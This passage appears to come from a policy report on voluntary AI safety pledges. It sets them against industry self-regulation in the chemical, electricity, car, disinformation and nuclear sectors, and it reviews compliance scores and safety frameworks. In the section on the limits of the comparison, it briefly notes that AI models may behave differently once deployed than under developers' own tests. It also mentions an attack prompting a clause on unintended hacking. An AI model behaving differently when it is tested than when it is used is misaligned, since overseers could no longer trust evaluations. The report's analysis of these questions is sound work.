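A lone volunteer has to make the entire cut and earns 84, while the free rider earns 100. Each would earn only 64 under the tax, so one firm volunteers and the other does nothing. With more firms, the only stable group that meets the limit is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. In any larger group, a member could leave without triggering the tax, so a firm joins only if the deal would fail without it. The industry as a whole gains, but the same reduction costs society more because only a few firms make it.

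Free riding may explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 White House accord. If six signatures were enough to hold off a law, the two companies could benefit without hiring an auditor. This explanation is uncertain because both had the same incentive in 2023 and signed then.

### Whether a pledge weakens the demand for law

All of these models assume that voluntary action makes people less keen on regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this assumption in survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom press for environmental rules. The experiments described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to each group. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation. The researchers studied activists with the help of Audubon,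 a conservation organisation, so the effect isn't confined to people who had never thought about the subject.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is the best evidence that companies have a political reason to sign as a group, and it fits the version of the example in which the last signature counts most. The effect also gives a government that wants to avoid legislating a reason to press the last reluctant company to sign.

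*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* argues that shallow but coordinated measures are the most efficient outcome for the firms in an industry. Each firm does the same small amount, so none falls behind, and the measures shield all of them from political pressure. But if critics can show the public that the measures are shallow, citizens may turn against the whole industry.

A survey experiment can't show how long such an effect lasts, because participants read about a programme and answer questions, whereas in politics opponents reply. Opponents of the 2026 accord replied immediately. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, the head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, telling NPR that the risks would fall only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The subject also matters, because most people have an idea of what cleaner air would be worth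 to them, but few have one about thresholds for dangerous capabilities. That might make them easier to reassure, or it might make them give less weight to a promise from an AI company.

### What lawmakers were considering at each signing

| Joint pledge | Rule in prospect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | An executive order that officials were already drafting | President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
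| Seoul commitments | SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a milder law a year later |
| EU code | None to forestall, since the AI Act was already law | The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 |
| 2026 White House accord | No federal bill with the president's support | Three proposals in Congress by early December |

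The companies that signed in July 2023 are unlikely to have expected to prevent all regulation. The White House announced the same day that it was preparing an executive order, and the commitments were to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Biden signed the order on 30 October. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their red-teaming had found. The companies had already made voluntary commitments on security and testing in July.

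The commitments may have made the order milder. The order required companies to report their tests but did not specify which tests a model had to pass. But the limits of presidential power explain this at least as well, because a president cannot set up a licensing system without Congress. Congress passed no such law, even though Sam Altman had suggested licensing to a Senate committee that May. The voluntary commitments outlasted the order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

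The Seoul commitments are the hardest case for this explanation. On 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed, the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval and California's Senate passed SB 1047. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator that accepts the promise gives up the law in return. The British and South Korean governments had no control over lawmaking in Brussels or Sacramento, and South Korea passed its own AI law that December. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill, but he objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. There is no sign that the Seoul commitments influenced him. The companies may still have hoped to reassure the public, as in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, but that would be a vague benefit to get from a promise to halt development.

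The obvious threat, federal legislation, was weak in September 2026. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for such legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked over. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that companies will offer little when a statute is this unlikely. The accord fits that prediction, because it contained few commitments that the leading companies weren't already meeting in some form.

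The model is less able to explain why the firms offered anything. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that economists may have cause and effect reversed. Governments sometimes use weak agreements, offering only publicity and a little technical help, because political opposition has blocked stronger tools. On this view, the accord came about because no law was going to pass and a president facing a worried public needed something to announce.

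Rules could also come from outside Congress. The administration had nearly issued an executive order on oversight in May and had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. State legislatures were also passing AI laws, and Duball notes that Congress had already tried to override them. A company worried about any of this had good reason to please Trump, who could restrain his own officials, veto a bill and support another attempt to override the states. This made him a much more useful convener than the hosts in Seoul.

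By December the threat had grown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Members of Congress had by then put forward three major proposals on frontier models, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, a power that the accord gives to nobody. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would add to these powers:

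- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not add binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

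On 3 December the White House task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines for "four central goals of its nonbinding accord", according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The timing fits regulatory anticipation, which predicts that firms offer more when the threat of regulation grows, but the signatories had always planned further meetings and the new offer wasn't much bigger. The companies now have a deadline for new internal controls, although nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" those controls are supposed to monitor, according to a Chinese report on the meeting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

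### From pledge to statute in California

A voluntary pledge can become the basis for a law, although critics often assume that it takes the place of one. The clearest example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it has applied since January 2026.

| Earlier promise | What SB 53 requires |
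|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds (Seoul) | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year |
| Publish what models can and cannot do (White House, 2023) | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Share information about risks (White House, 2023) | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
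| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| Halt if risk stays intolerable (Seoul) | No general duty to halt |

The resemblance is deliberate. In the Act's opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers were already voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Lawmakers could see from this practice that the duty was feasible, and the uneven reporting gave them a reason to impose it.

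The Act also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework includes a promise to halt under certain conditions, that promise becomes a legal duty for the company, even though the Act does not impose the same duty on every developer. Companies therefore have a new reason to be cautious about what they promise.

The pledges may have helped to limit the law, though they did not displace it. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 requires neither, and mostly mandates what the leading companies had already agreed to do. A legislator who copies an industry's common text can expect little resistance, while one who asks for more has to explain why the industry's standard isn't good enough. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a simpler explanation for the milder law, since anyone drafting a second bill knew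 what he would refuse to sign. The two explanations are compatible, because a legislature looking for something the governor would accept could find acceptable measures in the pledges.

OpenAI and Anthropic used their voluntary commitments in opposite ways during the debate. OpenAI openly tried to use a signature in place of a law. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt the idea in general, though SB 53 lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, partly because it would write into law what Anthropic and other developers already did. Anthropic also had an interest in the bill, since it already published a framework and had little to lose if its rivals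 had to publish one too.

SB 53 also addresses free riding in a way that a pledge can't, because its main duties apply whether or not a developer has signed anything. They cover every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

### Companies that ask for rules

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes a law for frontier developers that goes far beyond the accord he had signed seven weeks earlier. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI had also supported the executive order that the White House abandoned in May. If both companies were sincere, the simple form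 of regulatory anticipation, in which companies sign only to keep regulation away, is wrong about at least two of the six signatories.

The usual reply is that established companies like regulation when it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Innes and Sam (2008) include this among the reasons firms go beyond what the law demands, because a firm that has already met a tough standard may hope the government will impose it on rivals that haven't. A team to handle government evaluators might cost $50 million a year, a negligible sum for a company with tens of billions in revenue but more than a start-up could afford. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".

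Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing fit Sacks's reading, since Anthropic already does both and would face little added expense. The waiting period doesn't fit nearly as well. It would first restrict whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic was widely thought to be ahead. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, also does little to keep out newcomers, because its revenue threshold spares small developers from the main duties.

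A company can believe that a law is necessary and still prefer the version that suits it best. If it expects a law to pass eventually, it has good reason to take part when officials write it, whether or not it wants the law.

It is harder to explain why a company that wants a strong law would sign a weak pledge. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, modest voluntary measures reduce support for regulation most when everybody joins, so by signing the accord Anthropic helped reduce support for the law it was about to propose. Amodei may have expected the accord to become a draft for legislation, as the safety frameworks had in California. Or Anthropic may have felt unable to refuse a president whose government had withdrawn two of the company's models that summer. Zuckerberg, who had helped stop the May order, signed the same accord, so one cannot tell from the signatures that he and Amodei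 wanted different things from Congress.

### The EU code, where the law came first

None of this applies directly to the EU code. The AI Act had been in force for almost a year when the code appeared, and its duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025 whether or not anyone signed. In terms of the earlier example, the chance of the rule was already 100 percent. A company could still reduce its own cost of complying.

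Only companies that sign get that saving, so a developer can't free-ride on its rivals and has no need to wait for them. We would therefore expect companies to sign when it suits them rather than all at once, and to accept only the parts they find worthwhile, as xAI did.

The Act sets out duties in general terms, such as documenting a model or assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the code describes measures that would fulfil them. Once the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had assessed the code as adequate, providers could rely on it to demonstrate compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission confirmed this status at the start of August 2025. Signing doesn't make a company immune, and the Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for official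 European technical standards.

The practical benefit of signing is more favourable treatment by officials. The European Commission says that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. It also promised that if a company had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it to catch up. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties that chapter covers.

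A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance in another way and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with what the code recommends, so even a company that rejects the code may end up measuring itself against it. A non-signatory may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to a model after release, and more requests for access to the model so that officials can evaluate it.

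According to Bertuzzi, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code. An older American pollution programme used a stricter idea of "voluntary". Innes and Sam quote the Environmental Protection Agency's assurance that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that stayed out would get no special scrutiny and companies that joined would get no relief. The EU code does not meet that standard, because the Commission asks non-signatories more questions. The Commission says it has to do this because it knows less about how they comply. That is reasonable, but a company that doesn't sign will face the extra questions whatever the motive for them.

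Companies can still shape this rule even though they couldn't forestall it. They took part in drafting the code, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. Because a signatory can withdraw at any time, the Commission has to consider which large developers it would lose by making the next version stricter.

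## What joint pledges achieved in other industries

The models of regulatory threats predict that companies will offer more when a law looks likely, but most AI pledges are too recent to show how these bargains turn out. Companies in older industries have made similar pledges, and for some of those pledges researchers have years of data on what the signatories did afterward.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

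On 3 December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It remains the deadliest industrial accident on record. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, ratified a common programme called Responsible Care. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version of it.

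The American text had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. It specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

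King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used factories' compulsory reports of toxic releases to test whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the estimated norm for its size and line of business. This kept a large solvent plant from looking worse than a small soap factory merely because of its size or products.

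Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they did not improve any faster. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by about 2.

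The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members of Responsible Care could point to large, real reductions after they signed. Anyone who looked only at members would have judged the programme a success, even though it had no detectable effect on the companies' behaviour.

King and Lenox considered some explanations more favourable to the programme. It may have drawn activists' attention to the companies outside it, which would explain why those improved. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. And the data don't cover accidents, which were the public's original fear. Still, the results fit the cheap-talk explanation well. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the problems involved: adverse selection, where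 poor performers join in order to look like good ones, and moral hazard, where members relax once they have joined.

The programme later became stricter. According to a reply to the research quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

### Why one firm's accident is every firm's problem

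*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) offers an explanation for why the industry kept up a programme that did so little for emissions. Outsiders can't easily tell a safe chemical plant from a dangerous one, so an accident at one company makes them think worse of the whole industry. The companies share a reputation roughly as fishermen share a fishing ground, and any of them can spoil it for the rest.

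Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured how far the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations departed, over the next five days, from what the overall market would predict. The firm that had the accident lost about 1 percent of its value on average. The losses of other firms in the same line of business depended on the period.

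| Period | Typical loss for other firms after an accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

After Bhopal, an average accident cost a competitor about as much as it cost the company responsible. The harm to competitors fell after 1990, and fading memories of Bhopal do not seem to explain the fall, because adding the time since the disaster to Barnett and King's model explained nothing further. They also found that the industry was better protected because accidents at member firms did less damage to other companies than before. Members were no safer from other firms' accidents than non-members were.

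Rivals that share a reputation can all gain from a common standard, but the shared reputation doesn't give any of them a reason to keep to it. Suppose each of six firms has a 10 percent chance of an accident, which would cost it 100 and each of the others 20. Precautions cost 7 and halve the chance. A firm that takes them alone saves 5 percent of 100, which is 5, so it loses money by doing so. If all six take them, each firm also saves 5 percent of 20 for each of its five rivals, which adds another 5. Each then pays 7 to save 10, a net gain of 3. But a firm that skips the precautions while the others take them pays nothing and still gains the 5 from its rivals' precautions.

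The firms also have a cheaper option, which is public relations. If a campaign costing 2 persuaded people to stop blaming the whole industry, each firm would save the entire expected loss from its rivals' accidents, which is 5 × 10 percent × 20 = 10. That beats the precautions, and no firm has to change how it runs its plants. Responsible Care included thousands of plant tours and a lot of outreach to local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King think this flow of information is probably what protected the industry. Together with King and Lenox's results, this suggests that Responsible Care was quite effective for the companies but did little about pollution.

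The timing of the AI incidents of 2026 fits this account, since that year's White House accord and its clause on unintended hacking followed the Hugging Face attack and the signatories' own disclosures. It also fits that Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had previously shown little interest in oversight, did most to bring the accord about. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes have appeared only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

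Other facts fit the shared-reputation explanation less well. The class action over the attack named OpenAI, not the industry, and the models the government forced off the market in June were Anthropic's. The leading AI developers are few and well known, so people can blame them individually, which was hardly possible with hundreds of chemical companies. Nobody has published a share-price study of the AI incidents like Barnett and King's, and the method would miss Anthropic, which was still preparing to sell shares to the public that September. The 2023 and Seoul pledges came before any such incident. Shared reputation therefore plausibly helps explain the 2026 White House accord, but companies making the earlier pledges could at most have feared future damage to it.

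### Early and late joiners in the electricity industry

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration looked into a system of tradable emission credits. Electricity companies would have been among the first affected. Their trade associations and the Department of Energy responded with a voluntary programme, Climate Challenge, and signed its general terms on Earth Day 1994. The department wrote openly on the programme's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

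Each company then signed its own agreement, where it chose how much to cut by 2000 and promised to report every year. Companies could leave at any time, and there was no penalty for leaving or for missing a target. By the end there were 124 agreements, covering about 60 percent of the industry's 1990 output.

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) followed 132 large investor-owned companies. After more than a year of negotiating the terms, 62 of them joined at a ceremony in March 1995 attended by Vice President Al Gore. Another 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out. Companies that join may be the ones that would cut emissions anyway, so the researchers first estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or never. They then used those estimates to help explain each company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from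 1996 to 2000.

| Group | Result compared with companies outside |
|---|---|
| Early joiners | Cut emissions significantly more (14.1%) |
| Late joiners | No significant difference |
| All participants together | No significant difference (1.6%) |

The direction of the early joiners' result is more reliable than its size. The paper gives a worked example in which an early joiner goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a drop of about 70 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 14.1. A statistical correction also can't fully separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which kinds of companies joined it.

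Differences between the two groups help explain the result. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They spent more on dealing with regulators, were more prominent in their markets, and had already invested in pollution controls. They therefore had reason to fear a law and had already done some of the work of complying with it. Late joiners had invested less in those controls than even the companies that stayed out. They may have signed because not joining had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put one utility, Virginia Power, on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined.

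Although both groups signed up to the same programme, regulatory anticipation fits the behaviour of the early joiners, and cheap talk fits that of the late ones. The result also qualifies the idea that a signing ceremony is only for show, since the companies that signed together on the day were the ones that acted. They had also helped to write the terms, which may matter more than when they signed. If AI companies behave the same way, the seven that negotiated the 2023 White House commitments should have done more than the nine that joined later. Scores of their compliance can test this prediction.

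Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that the early joiners tolerated the others because leaving in protest would have attracted attention and might have ended an arrangement that the early joiners needed most. Anthropic may face a similar choice if another signatory of the 2026 accord does only the minimum.

### The carmakers' 140 grams

Unlike the chemical and electricity programmes, the carmakers' promise set a single numerical target. In 1998 the European manufacturers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise in 1999, with a deadline of 2009. *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* (2006), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, puts the European target at 25 percent below the 1995 level. The Commission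 had adopted a strategy on car emissions in 1995 and was prepared to propose a law if the industry failed.

The yearly falls in the table follow from the final figures in the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

| Association | 2000 | 2007 | At its deadline | Yearly fall, 2000–07 | Yearly fall, 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
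| European | 169.2 g | 157.0 g | 152.3 g (2008) | 1.7 g | 6.0 g |
| Japanese | 179.6 g | 159.5 g | 142.6 g (2009) | 2.9 g | 8.5 g |
| Korean | 184.2 g | 161.1 g | 141.8 g (2009) | 3.3 g | 9.7 g |

All three missed, the Japanese and Koreans narrowly. The Europeans had made about three-quarters of the cut they promised.

The rate of progress roughly tripled after 2007. In February of that year, the Commission had announced that it would propose binding limits because the industry would not make enough progress without them. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes carmakers' new fuel-saving models to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The recession then pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and several governments paid people to scrap old ones. The law accounts for some of the improvement, but it is impossible to tell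 how much from these figures.

The numerical target at least made failure visible early. In 2005, *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts*, published by the environmental managers' institute IEMA, reported that all three carmakers' associations were off track. It gave the annual rate of cuts each would need to catch up, from 2.8 percent for the Europeans to 3.6 percent for the Koreans. Nobody could have calculated such rates from a promise to make "ongoing" reductions. Official data could arrive about 20 months late, but lawmakers still had time to act.

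The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and 95 grams from 2020. The associations had pledged an average across all their members, so a company that sold heavy cars could leave the reductions to its rivals. The regulation fixed this by giving each manufacturer, or group that chooses to pool its results, its own target and a charge for exceeding it. It kept the pledge's way of measuring emissions and the monitoring that officials had set up during the pledge, much as California's lawmakers later built on AI companies' safety frameworks.

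### Twitter leaves the disinformation code

Companies can also withdraw from joint pledges. In 2018, after alarm about Russian interference in elections, Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed an EU code of practice on disinformation. Their promises included cutting off advertising money to sites that spread falsehoods and acting against fake accounts. The European Commission had said that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. In a 2020 assessment, the Commission found that companies applied the code unevenly and that the code lacked common indicators for measuring progress. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and regular reports.

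Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. The company's first report under the new code, early in 2023, was much less detailed than its competitors', and in May it withdrew from the code, which had no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, answered that Twitter's obligations remained, because the Digital Services Act would apply to the largest platforms from that August, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company under that law.

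No other large platform followed Twitter out that summer. If the companies had been keeping their promises only because the others did, at least some would probably have relaxed when a major competitor left. A simpler explanation is that they stayed because of the approaching law, which would cover them whether they signed or not, and the code offered a way to prepare for it. But law can also drive companies away from voluntary commitments. Google had kept its fact-checking commitments on paper while the code was voluntary. In early 2025, as the Commission prepared to make the code a formal part of the Digital Services Act, Google told the Commission it would drop them.

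The EU's AI code has the same structure, in that developers can leave it freely but a binding law backs it. But a developer that left the 2026 White House accord would be accountable only to the president and the press.

### What separated the pledges that worked

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. Its founding chairman made the shared-reputation argument when he said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with a small number of companies that regulation largely shielded from competition. It also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute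 twice sent the commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

| Programme | Measurable target | Outside checks | Penalty | Threat of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No | No | Expulsion, never used | Diffuse | Members improved no faster |
| Climate Challenge | Chosen by each company | Officials reviewed companies' own reports | None | Strongest for early joiners | Only early joiners did more |
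| Carmakers' promise | Yes | Official data, often late | None | Explicit from 2007 | All missed, two narrowly |
| Disinformation code | Few | Partial | None | Law adopted in 2022 | Uneven; one major exit |
| Nuclear institute | Detailed standards | Yes | Regulator could close a plant | Regulator already in place | Safer plants, in Rees's judgement |

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. A measurable target was not enough for the European carmakers. A penalty that nobody expects to be used, such as expulsion from the chemical association, is about as ineffective as no penalty. Such penalties go unused partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. King and Lenox concluded that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", who have enough access to judge compliance and no commercial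 stake in the result. King's later essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, adds that effective programmes have a forum for revising their rules.

For a threat of legislation to make companies keep a joint pledge, they must believe that the government will legislate if they fail and hold off if they succeed. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) compared agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. It found that companies and regulators carried out agreements where the regulator could make credible commitments, which was harder where many bodies share power and policymaking is open to outsiders. By that reasoning, Washington is poorly placed to make such a bargain, because a president who praises an accord can't promise that Congress, the states and the courts will leave its signatories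 alone.

### How far the comparison goes

All the numerical findings above depend on quantities instruments can measure. A gram of carbon dioxide is the same at every company. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

Like the AI pledges, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program consisted mostly of internal procedures. But researchers could judge it by companies' emissions, while outsiders mostly have nothing comparable to examine when an AI company red-teams its models or forms an internal safety team. The harms that matter most are also rare. Even in the chemical industry, King and Lenox considered accidents too infrequent to reveal much about a single firm.

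The carmakers' figures, though carefully measured, could still mislead because they came from laboratory tests, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road widened over the years. AI developers also test their own products under conditions they largely choose, and a model may behave differently once people use it.

There are also very few AI companies. King and Lenox could compare members with about 1,400 non-members, but almost every leading American AI developer has signed something, so there is hardly anyone to compare signatories with. And the car and electricity pledges ran for five to ten years with technology that changed slowly. Frontier models change so much in one year that the same procedure can end up protecting against much less.

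## Whether AI companies kept their pledges

Researchers have nothing like the emissions data from chemical plants, so they mostly judge whether AI companies kept their pledges by comparing what the companies publish about themselves with the wording of each promise. This works fairly well for a promise to publish a document, but badly for a promise to guard something or to stop doing something.

### The 2023 White House commitments

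The fullest study covers the oldest pledge, the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words, and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A company scored 1 if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

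One indicator is based on the promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To pass, a company had to say it has such a team, and its documents had to show that the team has enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection passed because their teams take part in pre-launch model reviews and can use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other fourteen companies got 0. They include OpenAI, which certainly employs such staff, so a 0 means only that the researchers found too little public evidence.

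Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
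| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average for all sixteen companies is 53.3 percent. This figure comes from the paper's main text and agrees with the group averages, but abstracts of different versions give 52, 53 or 54. The text lists Adobe at 36.7 percent, which must be a misprint for 50, because only 50 produces the reported averages.

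As expected from the history of Climate Challenge, the seven companies that negotiated the White House text scored higher than the nine that joined later, at 69 percent against 41. But six of the seven, the same six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, develop frontier models and employ people to write long safety documents. The seventh, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and scored no better than Palantir or Scale AI. The other six companies' shared traits therefore probably matter more than when they signed. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so they have to do little to keep a promise to protect the weights of frontier models. Apple signed only five months before the researchers' cut-off date.

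The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Secrecy explains part of this, since a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves. Secrecy can't explain the next-lowest average, 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

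Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent, but many got full marks because they make neither. All sixteen publish what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies did well where the promise didn't apply to them or helped sales, as the cheap-talk explanation predicts, although a sincere company would also start with the easy promises.

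Some companies have judged their own work more generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that goes beyond public documents. Salesforce pointed to its reward programme for reported flaws without saying whether the programme covers its AI systems.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) still apply by their own terms, but few signatories have mentioned them since the change of president. In March 2025 a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from the transparency pages of its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The other fifteen signatories do not appear to have made similar statements.

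### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The central Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when sixteen companies signed in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and keeps a list of these frameworks. Naver published one that summer, as did Magic, a small developer of coding models that joined the commitments later.

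Most of the others waited until the deadline, the French summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. In the days before it, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks, and xAI published a draft. In all, ten of the twenty signatories met the deadline with a finished framework, or eleven counting xAI's draft. Nvidia's framework came out at about the same time.

In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still named the same twelve companies. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR put neither on its main list. The remaining six, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing. By June 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no public framework. The companies that missed the deadline evidently felt little pressure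 to publish late, probably because the summit was over and nobody was waiting for their documents.

Mistral may have a framework that it hasn't published. It signed the EU code, which requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk. An unpublished framework would still fall short of the Seoul promise to publish one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records whether each of the twelve frameworks includes certain elements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

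| Company | Framework before Seoul | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
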